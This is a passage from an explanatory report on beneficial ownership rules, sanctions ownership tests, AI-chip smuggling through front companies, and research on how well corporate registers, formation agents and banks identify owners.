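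The rule covers ownership but not control. Suppose a sanctioned man owns 60% of a trading house and sells 11% to a loyal cousin. The rule no longer applies to the company because he owns only 49%, but he keeps control because the cousin votes as he asks. He could also keep control through a right to appoint the directors, or through a large loan to the company that he can call in whenever they disobey him.

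OFAC can respond by adding the trading house to its list by name, which takes time and evidence, or by treating the sale to the cousin as a pretence. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agency has published guidance on such "sham transactions", including a list of warning signs, after seeing many transfers through trusts, companies and other opaque structures. The firm argues that this erodes the 50 Percent Rule, because a bank can no longer rely on the percentages alone and has to consider whether the seller really gave up the stake.

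The Treasury has had to bargain over control in at least one large case. In 2018 it put Oleg Deripaska, a Russian industrialist, and his energy and aluminium group En+ on its sanctions list. It removed En+ in January 2019, after Deripaska cut his stake from about 70% to under 45% and agreed to a limit of 35% of the votes. Dropping below half alone would have left him by far the largest shareholder, with plenty of influence over the board.

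Britain freezes a company's assets if a sanctioned person owns more than half of it or can get its affairs run as they wish. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal remarked that on this wording Vladimir Putin, who is under sanctions, might arguably control everything in Russia. The remark did not bind other courts, and a High Court judge soon read the test more narrowly, as one about influence that a person actually uses. Even on that reading, a British bank has to judge whether a sanctioned person controls a company, while an American bank can often just add up ownership shares.

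Both approaches assume that the bank knows something about the owners. The 50 Percent Rule legally applies to a new company as soon as a blocked person owns half of it, but a bank's software compares names with a list, and a new company won't be on it yet. Somebody first has to trace the owner, despite the obstacles described above, and by then the owner may have moved to another company.

### One tanker, one company

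Shipowners have long put each ship in its own company, for the same reason that Carlton split his taxis. The arrangement also suits the "shadow fleet", the mostly ageing tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Between October and December 2023, the US Treasury blocked eight companies that each owned one ship, for carrying Russian oil above the price cap, a limit of $60 a barrel on cargoes that use Western services. Kazan Shipping Incorporated, for example, owned the tanker *Kazan*.

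If the Treasury blocked only the company, the owner could sell the ship to a new company within days, so the Treasury lists the ship as well. A merchant ship has a seven-digit number from the International Maritime Organization, which it keeps for life even if its name, flag or owner changes. A port or an insurer can use that number to refuse the ship without knowing who really owns it. The Treasury listed 183 vessels on 10 January 2025, and the European Union had listed 557 by October 2025. Some crews broadcast the number of a scrapped ship, but a tanker is too large and expensive to replace every time it is listed. A company with no ship has no comparable permanent identifier, so its owner can close it and open another with a different name, number and address.

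### Front companies for AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. American prosecutors have described companies that existed at least partly to get round this requirement. Most of what follows is allegation, and most of the defendants have yet to stand trial.

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and ship them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors say that 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the group received more than $3.89 million from China.

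Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of newer Nvidia chips, with the help of more than $50 million in transfers from China. In a related case, prosecutors allege that buyers acting for others ordered chips as if for American customers, and that warehouse workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist.

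The sums grew in 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) concerns the owner of EarthMade Computer, who allegedly sent restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports, citing the indictment, that two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies rarely need that many AI servers, which suggests they were buying for someone else.

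An even larger case has a server manufacturer's co-founder among its defendants. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The manufacturer's auditors allegedly found thousands of dummy servers in the warehouse. Before a US government inspection, a camera recorded men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

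In December 2026 prosecutors added another defendant, a Chinese national. He allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

A company's beneficial owner may not be the person it is buying for, and in these cases the hidden party was usually the customer. Two of the Janford defendants, both living in the United States, owned and controlled the company. An accurate ownership register would have named them but would not have shown a supplier where the chips were going.

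Megaspeed itself is more opaque. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its parent, Swiftdata, moved its registered address to an interior design firm's premises in April 2026, according to Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026). An AFP reporter who visited the address of a company registered as Megaspeed (Thailand) found a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space, The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports. None of this proves wrongdoing, since many lawful companies have little at their registered address. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*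 (2026).

### The Affiliates Rule

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, along with its parent and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. The department had to name those related companies because its own version of the 50 Percent Rule was not in force.

The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose main blacklist is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on it. Unlike the Treasury's sanctions, these restrictions had never extended to subsidiaries, according to the law firm Fenwick. An American exporter could therefore sell to an unlisted company owned by a listed one, unless the unlisted company was merely a front for its parent.

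The Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September 2025, was meant to end that. Thompson Hine (2025) describes it as modelled on the Treasury's rule, and it calculates ownership the same way. In an example from the data company Kharon, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, which owns 50% of Company D. The two stakes add up to half of C, so the rule restricts C and therefore D. An exporter who knew that a foreign customer had a listed owner also had to find out the size of the stake, or get a licence if they couldn't.

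The rule also kept the Treasury rule's weakness of covering ownership but not control, although BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. It extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its owners. Listing Swiftdata would have covered any foreign company of which it owned at least half, but listing only Megaspeed would have left Swiftdata free to buy. The rule exempts companies based in the United States, so it could not have applied to Janford even if Janford's owners had been listed.

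The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks in South Korea between Presidents Trump and Xi. China suspended its new limits on exports of rare earths and magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The White House presented the rule's suspension as part of the deal with China, but Thompson Hine points out that it covers affiliates in every country. BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by about 245, according to Thomson Reuters. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, because some exporters would have dropped a doubtful customer without applying for a licence.

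The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect that day and extended it until 10 January 2027. In December 2026, the Entity List therefore applies only to the companies and addresses named on it. Selling through an unlisted subsidiary that acts as a front would probably still break the law, as Kharon notes from BIS's guidance, but a prosecutor would have to show that the subsidiary was a front.

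Ten days after the extension, BIS brought in a chip rule that depends less on names. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the chips might be sent on to China. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can qualify for an exemption. Otherwise, exporters need a licence to supply any company in Singapore, new or old, whoever owns it. The drawback is that honest buyers in those five countries also have to wait for a licence.

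## What do beneficial ownership rules require?

A bank can apply the 50 Percent Rule only to a company whose owners it can identify. Beneficial ownership rules make the company do most of the work of identifying them, by requiring it to report its owners to the state and to report any changes.

### Seven choices

Anyone drafting a beneficial ownership rule has to decide which entities must report, who counts as an owner, what information to record, who checks it, how soon companies must report changes, who can see the records, and what the penalty is for breaking the rule.

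The FATF's Recommendations 24 and 25 set the international minimum. They are not binding law, but governments assess one another against them and the FATF publishes the results. Before Recommendation 24, which covers companies, was revised in March 2022, a country could comply by making sure that investigators could get ownership information from somewhere, such as a company's bank. Now the company must hold the information, and so must a public body, using a register or an equally efficient system. The revision also bans new bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper certificate, and requires nominees to disclose that they are nominees.

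Recommendation 25 covers trusts. Since a discretionary trust may have no clear owner, the February 2023 version requires trustees to identify everyone with a role in it: the person who supplied the property, the trustees, any "protector" who supervises them, the beneficiaries or the group they belong to, and anyone else with effective control. It does not require a central register of trusts.

The table compares these standards with three sets of rules. The American column shows the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) as it worked in 2024, before the Treasury narrowed it. The European column shows the regulation and directive that the EU adopted in 2024. Most of their provisions apply from July 2027.

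| Choice | FATF | US (CTA in 2024) | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies formed in the country, and foreign ones with sufficient links to it | Corporations, LLCs and similar entities, with 23 exemptions | Companies and limited liability partnerships, except most listed ones | Companies, trusts, and foreign entities with certain ties to the EU |
| Who counts as owner | Whoever ultimately owns or controls the company; any ownership threshold may be at most 25% | 25% or more, or substantial control | More than 25% of shares or votes, power to appoint most directors, or significant influence or control | 25% or more, or control by other means |
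| What goes on record | Enough to identify the owner and the means of control | Name, birth date, address, number and image of an identity document | Name, birth date, nationality, addresses, type of control | Similar details, plus a description of any chain of companies |
| Who checks | Each country decides, but checks must use independent sources | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Companies House or an authorised agent checks identity | The register, which can inspect companies |
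| Time to file a change | A reasonable period, such as a month | 30 days | 14 days | 28 days |
| Who may look | Authorities; public access is optional | Authorised agencies, and banks with the customer's consent | Anyone, free of charge | Authorities, businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, people with a legitimate interest |
| Penalty | "Proportionate and dissuasive" | $500 a day before inflation; up to two years in prison for wilful breaches | Up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine | Each member state decides |

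### One chain, three lists of owners

Suppose a company called Harbour Foods has three shareholders. Lakeside Holdings owns 60%, Ben owns 25% and Carla, the chief executive, owns 15%. Ana owns 50% of Lakeside, Dev owns 30% and Ella owns 20%. A shareholder agreement lets Dev appoint most of Harbour's directors.

Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives Ana 30% of Harbour (50% of 60%). Dev has 18% and Ella 12%. The next table shows whom Harbour would have to report if it and Lakeside were both formed in the country concerned.

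| Person | Share of Harbour | CTA | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30%, through Lakeside | Yes | Only on Lakeside's own record | Yes |
| Ben | 25% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | 15%, chief executive | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | 18%, through Lakeside; appoints most directors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ella | 12%, through Lakeside | No | No | No |

Under the CTA, Ana and Ben meet the ownership test, which covers anyone with a stake of 25% or more. Carla and Dev qualify through "substantial control". Under American rules, this covers senior officers such as a chief executive, anyone who can appoint or remove senior officers or most of the board, and anyone else who directs important decisions. Carla qualifies because of her job and Dev because he has the right to choose directors. If someone acts as a nominee, the rules count the person they act for instead.

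The British threshold is more than 25%, so Ben misses it by one share. Ana is not reported either, because British law attributes a company's shares to someone higher up the chain only if that person has a majority stake in the company, and she has exactly half of Lakeside. Harbour instead reports Lakeside, which has its own entry on the register listing Ana and Dev. Under British guidance, a chief executive is also not a "person with significant control" simply for doing the job. The EU result falls between the American and British ones, because the EU rules multiply stakes as the American rules do but normally leave out managers.

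The tests also differ when ownership is scattered. If five friends each held 20% of a company and none had special rights, none of them would meet any of the ownership tests. Under the CTA, the company would still have to name someone, since somebody must run it. An EU company would report its senior managers and state that it had found no owner, while a British company could state that it had no person with significant control.

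Maria, who controls Northgate Storage through a trust, would have to be named under all three sets of rules. In Britain, her power to dismiss the trustee is enough. Under the CTA, a person owns a trust's shares if nobody else can receive its income and capital. For a discretionary trust with several possible beneficiaries, the CTA would usually require naming the trustee, and perhaps nobody else.

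### The Corporate Transparency Act

When Congress passed the CTA, it found that American states were forming more than two million corporations and LLCs a year, mostly without asking who owned them. Since 2018, banks had had to identify the owners of companies that opened accounts, but a company could exist for years without an American bank account. The act was part of the annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

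The CTA put the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, in charge of the register. FinCEN's reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024. Existing companies had a year to file, companies formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30. New companies also had to name their "company applicants", the people who filed the formation papers or directed the filing.

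GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, lists the 23 exemptions. Most cover businesses that already report to a regulator, such as banks, insurers and listed companies. Another covers "large operating companies", which have more than 20 full-time employees, over $5 million a year in receipts and an office in the United States. FinCEN officials told GAO that Congress exempted some groups because their owners were on record elsewhere and others because it thought they were unlikely to launder money.

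Some of those other records contain little information about who owns or controls an organisation. A money transmitter names only one owner or controlling person when it registers with FinCEN, and Montana does not license money transmitters. A charity's tax return may name another organisation as its trustee and so identify no human.

The exemptions meant that mainly small companies had to report, because a shell company looks like a small business on paper. A café with four employees had to file the same form as an LLC whose only asset was a bank account. FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to report.

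FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) repeats the bureau's earlier estimates of labour costs: $21.7 billion for initial reports and $1.0 billion for updates in the first year, then $3.3 billion and $2.3 billion in each later year. The first-year figure for initial reports averages about $670 a company. In its 2022 rule, FinCEN had estimated about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,600 for a complex one, so a typical café would have paid far less than the average.

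Opponents of the rules tend to emphasize the total burden of compliance. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites nearly $30 billion in costs and more than 150 million hours of work over two years.

### In the courts

Small-business groups sued before most companies had filed. Their main constitutional argument was that forming a company is a matter for the states, and that merely owning one is not interstate commerce that Congress may regulate. Some also argued that requiring the reports was an unreasonable search. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama accepted the first argument, but his order protected only the plaintiffs. An appeals court reversed his decision in December 2025.

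On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline for existing companies, a Texas judge blocked the act nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted that order on 23 January 2025, but a second Texas judge had already suspended the reporting rule, and his order lasted until 18 February. FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March, but on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against American citizens or companies.

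More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to hear a constitutional challenge to the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). Congress could also settle the dispute by repealing the act. The New England Real Estate Journal reported that a House bill to do so had 191 cosponsors when it reached a committee vote in April 2026.

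### The exemption for American companies

The CTA lets the Treasury exempt further classes of entity if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" to investigators. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree in writing. FinCEN used that power in its interim rule of 26 March 2025 to exempt every company formed in the United States. It used a more general power to excuse foreign companies from reporting any American owners.

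The final rule of August 2026 made both exemptions permanent. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the number of companies covered fell from about 32 million to about 20,000, a cut of more than 99.9%. The rule also freed foreign companies from naming Americans who helped them register. Americans with a FinCEN ID, a number that stands in for personal details on ownership reports, no longer have to keep those details up to date.

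FinCEN also announced that it would delete what exempt companies and people had already filed. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), it had received about 15 million reports from American companies before the interim rule, so fewer than half of the expected companies had filed. FinCEN plans to sweep the database once, using evidence such as an American passport or driving licence to identify what to delete. It does not expect to delete information that arrives after 10 February 2027.

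Federal agencies need permission from the National Archives to destroy records. FinCEN asked for it, and the public comment period closed on 30 November 2026. As of 1 December, Pycraft had found no decision.

### Treasury's reasons and the replies

The Treasury's main argument is that most of the companies affected are small businesses whose owners have done nothing wrong, and that the benefits of their reports do not justify the burden. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent says the change removes red tape "without compromising our national security". FinCEN justifies the deletion by citing privacy and the risk of a data breach, and it sees little reason to keep sensitive details that it could no longer demand.

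Critics reply that criminals use American companies too. Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) cites the Zheng drug trafficking organisation, which used front companies in Massachusetts to receive and repackage fentanyl. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, said the rule "undermines the clear intent of the law", as the FACT Coalition's *Senators, Law Enforcement Groups, and Transparency Advocates Condemn Final Rule* (2026) reports.

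GAO's narrower finding was that the Treasury had not worked out how to fill the gap its exemption created, even though the department's own 2026 risk assessment described shell companies laundering money from drugs, fraud and cybercrime. The Treasury disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it identify ways to address the risk.

In its evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, the FATF praised American financial intelligence and law enforcement but rated the country's ownership transparency "Low", as it had in 2016. According to Pycraft, the assessors found that the United States had not shown that the smaller scope matched the risks. They acknowledged that investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but said that scattered information and slow access made this hard to do systematically. The FATF asked the country to restore reporting by American owners and placed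 it in "enhanced follow-up", a closer form of monitoring that is separate from the "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses.

The Treasury is right that nearly all the filers were honest, but their reports could still be useful, because an investigator does not know in advance which LLC is the shell. A register is valuable largely because investigators can look up any company in it. The exemption is also easy to exploit, because it depends on where a company was formed. A foreign owner who registers a BVI company in Delaware must report, but can avoid this by forming a Delaware LLC for $110 instead, since states generally let foreigners form companies on the same terms as residents.

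A better argument for the Treasury would have been that FinCEN did not check what companies filed, so a criminal could give a false name while honest owners paid for accurate reports. But filing a false report was a crime, and checking the reports would have been another way to fix the problem.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to overturn both rules. They argue that a power to exempt a class of entities does not extend to nearly all the entities Congress meant to cover. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) adds that FinCEN failed to consult the other two departments properly, although FinCEN says both agreed in writing. The states also want the court to stop the deletion, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting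 Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has already begun.

The act's text gives the Treasury some support, since it allows exemptions for "any" class. However, Weissinger and McClanahan (2026) note in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that, after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law and must decide for themselves whether Congress gave the agency so much power. A later administration could also restore reporting unless Congress repeals the act, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

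### What still applies in the United States

The CTA still covers companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state. They must report their own details and their non-American owners within 30 days of registering, so a company whose owners are all American reports no owners. The penalties have not changed.

Banks must still ask companies, including American ones, who owns them when they open an account, under a separate regulation called the Customer Due Diligence Rule. In February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the rule, so a bank no longer has to repeat the check each time an existing customer opens another account, unless it has reason to doubt the earlier answers or its own risk procedures require a new check. FinCEN also has to revise the rule to fit the narrower CTA. The American Bankers Association has said that banks cannot carry the burden of identifying owners alone,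 according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). American lawyers, accountants and formation agents have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties, and the FATF gave the country its other "Low" rating because of this gap.

State law fills little of the gap. Most states ask for the names of a corporation's officers or directors, but not its shareholders, and some ask for an LLC's members or managers. Those named may be nominees or other companies. New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. But its definitions come from the CTA, and Troutman Pepper Locke describes it as covering foreign LLCs registered to do business in the state. It does not cover LLCs formed in New York.

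### Britain starts checking identities

Britain opened its register of people with significant control in 2016 and made it free to search. For years Companies House accepted nearly anything companies submitted. It had no general power to reject information that looked false or duty to check that a named owner existed.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar power to query and remove suspicious entries, and it made identity checks compulsory from 18 November 2025. Directors and people with significant control can prove their identity online with a document such as a passport, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant. Each person then receives a personal code to use for every company where they hold such a role. Someone behind 40 companies should therefore appear as one person, however each company spells their name and whatever address it gives.

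New directors have to verify their identity before they take office. Existing directors had to supply their verification code with their company's next annual confirmation statement, so their deadlines were spread over the following year. Existing owners who were not directors had to supply theirs in the first two weeks of their birth month. The transition was scheduled to end in November 2026, and Companies House expected six to seven million people to have verified by then. A director who acts without verifying commits an offence, and so does the company.

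The check establishes that a person is who they claim to be, but not that they own the company. A nominee with a genuine passport can pass it without disclosing who gives the orders, although lying to the registrar is a crime. To identify that person, somebody has to compare the filing with other evidence, such as bank records. The EU's new rules go further on paper, because they also require registers to check the ownership information and allow them to inspect a company's premises.

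### Who may look?

American reports were never public. FinCEN's (2023) access rule allowed the data to go only to authorised recipients, with safeguards against other uses. Federal agencies could request it for national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes, while state and local police needed a court's permission. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* reports that FinCEN later limited federal agencies' use of the data amid the lawsuits and rule changes.

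A 2015 EU directive required every member state to set up a central register of beneficial owners, open to authorities, to businesses with anti-money-laundering duties such as banks, and to anyone who could show a legitimate interest. After the Panama Papers, a 2018 directive let any member of the public see the information on companies without showing a legitimate interest.

In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule giving the public access to ownership registers in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. One of the claimants, the owner of a property company, said publication exposed him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. The court ruled that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, because anyone could learn about a person's investments and owners had little defence against misuse once their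 data had been copied.

The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was too hard to define, but the court said this difficulty did not justify opening the register to everyone. It also said that fighting money laundering was primarily a job for public authorities and for businesses such as banks. But it accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on financial crime had a legitimate interest. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days of the ruling.

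The 2024 directive sets out a procedure for applying the ruling. It names groups that have a legitimate interest, including journalists, academics and civil society organisations concerned with money laundering. It also includes people who are about to do business with a company and want to be sure that it isn't involved in money laundering. A register normally has 12 working days to answer a first application, and other member states should accept the approval. Member states had until July 2026 to write these provisions into national law.

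Some owners object even to limited access. In Italy, firms that hold assets in their own names for clients challenged the national register. In October 2024, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether giving people with a legitimate interest access to records on trusts and similar arrangements violates the same privacy rights.

Britain had left the EU, so it did not have to follow the 2022 ruling and has kept its register open. To protect owners, it withholds their exact birthday and home address, but the public can see their name, nationality, and month and year of birth. People at serious risk of violence can apply to have their details hidden.

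Open access matters most to people whom the authorities are unlikely to help. In Britain, Maria's unpaid supplier could look her up in a few minutes. In the EU, the supplier would have to show that a debt counts as a legitimate interest under a directive aimed mainly at money laundering. In the United States, the supplier could not have seen Maria's name even when the law required Northgate to report it.

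## Do ownership registers reduce abuse?

Whether ownership registers reduce abuse depends on whether companies file, whether the filings are true, and whether anybody behaves differently as a result. An open register doesn't help Maria's supplier if Northgate Storage never files, or names its owner's cousin instead of its owner. Even a complete and truthful register may achieve little if corrupt officials and sanctioned traders carry on as before. Researchers have good evidence on filing, partial evidence on accuracy and conflicting evidence on behaviour.

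### Most companies file

The campaign group Global Witness and a team of volunteer data scientists analysed the whole British register as it stood on 1 March 2018, less than two years after it opened. They found that 87% of companies, nearly 3.6 million, had named at least one owner. The average was 1.13 owners per company, so most companies had to enter only one person's name. Most of the others declared that they had no owner to report, which can be lawful. Companies House put outright non-compliance at about 1.5%.

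American companies had filed fewer than half of the expected reports before they were exempted, but the filing requirement had been suspended repeatedly, so that share doesn't reliably show how willing they were to file.

### Some filings cannot be true

The British register listed about 4,000 owners under two years old, according to Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021), which cites Global Witness's 2018 analysis. One owner had a date of birth in the future. Hundreds of companies were part of circular ownership structures, even though Britain bans them. Global Witness repeated the analysis in 2019 and found little improvement.

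| Companies that | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to have no owner | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| Name a foreign company that probably doesn't qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| Have an owner who controls over 100 companies | More than 9,000 | 6,711 |
| Belong to a circular structure | 328 | 487 |

These counts are a poor measure of dishonesty. Some entries are mistakes. A company part-owned by Jeremy Hunt, then a British cabinet minister, wrongly stated that it had no owner, and his spokesman blamed the accountant. Other entries have an innocent explanation. One man controlled 997 companies because he ran a formation agency, and most of them were probably shelf companies. The counts also miss anyone who gives a false but plausible name and birth date.

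Companies could abuse the register most easily by claiming to have no owner, because Companies House accepted the claim without evidence. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest lender, accused its former owners of taking $1.7 billion through fraudulent loans, most of which allegedly went to three British companies. In 2017 all three told the register that they had no owner to report. A false claim also hides who owns the companies further down the ownership chain. Global Witness counted another 46,042 companies whose ownership traced back to a company that had made this claim.

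The most recent large audit, *Insights from the UK's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025), examined 6.1 million entities. About 20% had declared no individual owner. One person was listed as the owner of 1,296 entities. One entity listed 41 owners, each with at least a quarter of the votes, which would add up to at least 1,025%.

Many companies in the 20% have done nothing wrong. Like Harbour Foods, they may lawfully report another registered company instead of a person, as Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom’s People with Significant Control register* points out. The audit also predates Britain's compulsory identity checks, which should remove entries that list toddlers or unborn children as owners, but not entries that list nominees.

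### Thousands of emails to formation agents

While registers accepted what companies reported without verifying it, any checking was left to gatekeepers, the businesses whose services an owner needs, such as formation agents and banks. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested formation agents in 2010 and 2011 by posing as customers. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants who wanted a company, valued confidentiality and asked what identity documents the firm would need.

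The researchers sent firms different versions of the email at random, so differences in the replies should reflect differences in the wording. The ordinary version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and worked on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the ordinary consultant but mentioned the FATF's rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

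A firm passed if it demanded a certified copy of a government photo identity document, usually a passport. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. One firm offered the supposed terrorist financier an anonymous company for an extra $25.

The table covers the international sample, which included only a few American firms. The percentages are shares of all emails sent, including unanswered ones. The remaining firms refused or asked for weaker identification.

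| Version of the email | No reply | Offered a company without identification | Demanded certified identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Mentions FATF rules | 48.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Mentions penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Offers extra payment | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |

Under international rules, firms should check risky customers more carefully, but these firms just replied to them less often. About a third of the firms that replied demanded certified identification, whoever was asking: 34% for the ordinary consultant, 33% for the corruption risk and 37% for the terrorism risk. Offering extra money made firms less likely to insist on certified documents, but no more likely to offer anonymous companies.

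Most of the firms that never replied were probably not screening out suspicious customers. When the researchers emailed these firms only to ask whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that too.

### Offshore centres did better than rich countries

Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones to be offered a company without identification. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. American firms answered fewer than a quarter of the emails, but 41.5% of those that answered did not ask for identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. American firms demanded certified documents in only ten replies.

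The most likely reason is regulation. Rich countries had pressed offshore centres for years to license formation agents and make them identify customers, while anyone in the United States could sell companies without a licence. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the results with a database of each country's laws. Agents were more compliant in countries with stricter laws, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. Poor countries also did better than rich ones, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle.

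The offshore scores may overstate how much incorporation agents know about who owns the companies they set up. The experiment tested what agents ask of strangers who contact them directly, but Mossack Fonseca dealt mostly with intermediaries. An agent like that could ask every stranger for a passport and still not know who owns thousands of its companies.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new ownership laws. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second list of firms was longer and the trade had changed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but it is hard to find any improvement in the figures. New public registers could not have affected the result much, because people could make entries in them without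 proof too. For example, the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

### Banks treat risky companies much like safe ones

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, so a bank can stop an owner whom the formation agent let through. For their next experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real companies in places with different reputations, including New Zealand, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands and Bangladesh. They then asked about 5,000 banks around the world to open accounts for these companies. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) reports that 22.7% of their 15,563 approaches got an answer.

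Banks refused more often when the email demanded secrecy or came from an entity in Pakistan, which the researchers had chosen to signal a terrorism risk. Otherwise, the company's home country and the wording of the email made little difference. Banks did not ask risky companies for more proof than safe ones, and they treated a company with a turnover of $30 million no better than one with $500,000. The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and they expected banks to react far more strongly to risk.

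Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest in *Banking bad?*, the published version, that banks follow fixed routines, with employees running through the same checklist for everyone. That would explain why banks neither favoured the rich customers, as greedy banks would, nor scrutinised the risky ones, as banks that feared fines would. Such routines break the rule that checks should match the risk, but a bank that demands the owner's passport from every company is still hard to fool. Banks may also save their harder questions for later in the application, after the stage that the emails tested.

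### Did disclosure scare buyers away from luxury homes?

If a register deters criminals, they should do less of whatever it exposes. American housing offered a way to test this. Before 2016, a company could buy a house in cash without anyone having to identify its owner, because that duty fell on mortgage lenders.

On 1 March 2016 FinCEN closed part of this gap. It ordered title insurers, which protect buyers against rival claims to a property, to report the owners of companies that paid cash for homes costing at least about $1 million in Miami-Dade or $3 million in Manhattan. Only the authorities could see the reports. FinCEN later extended the orders to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

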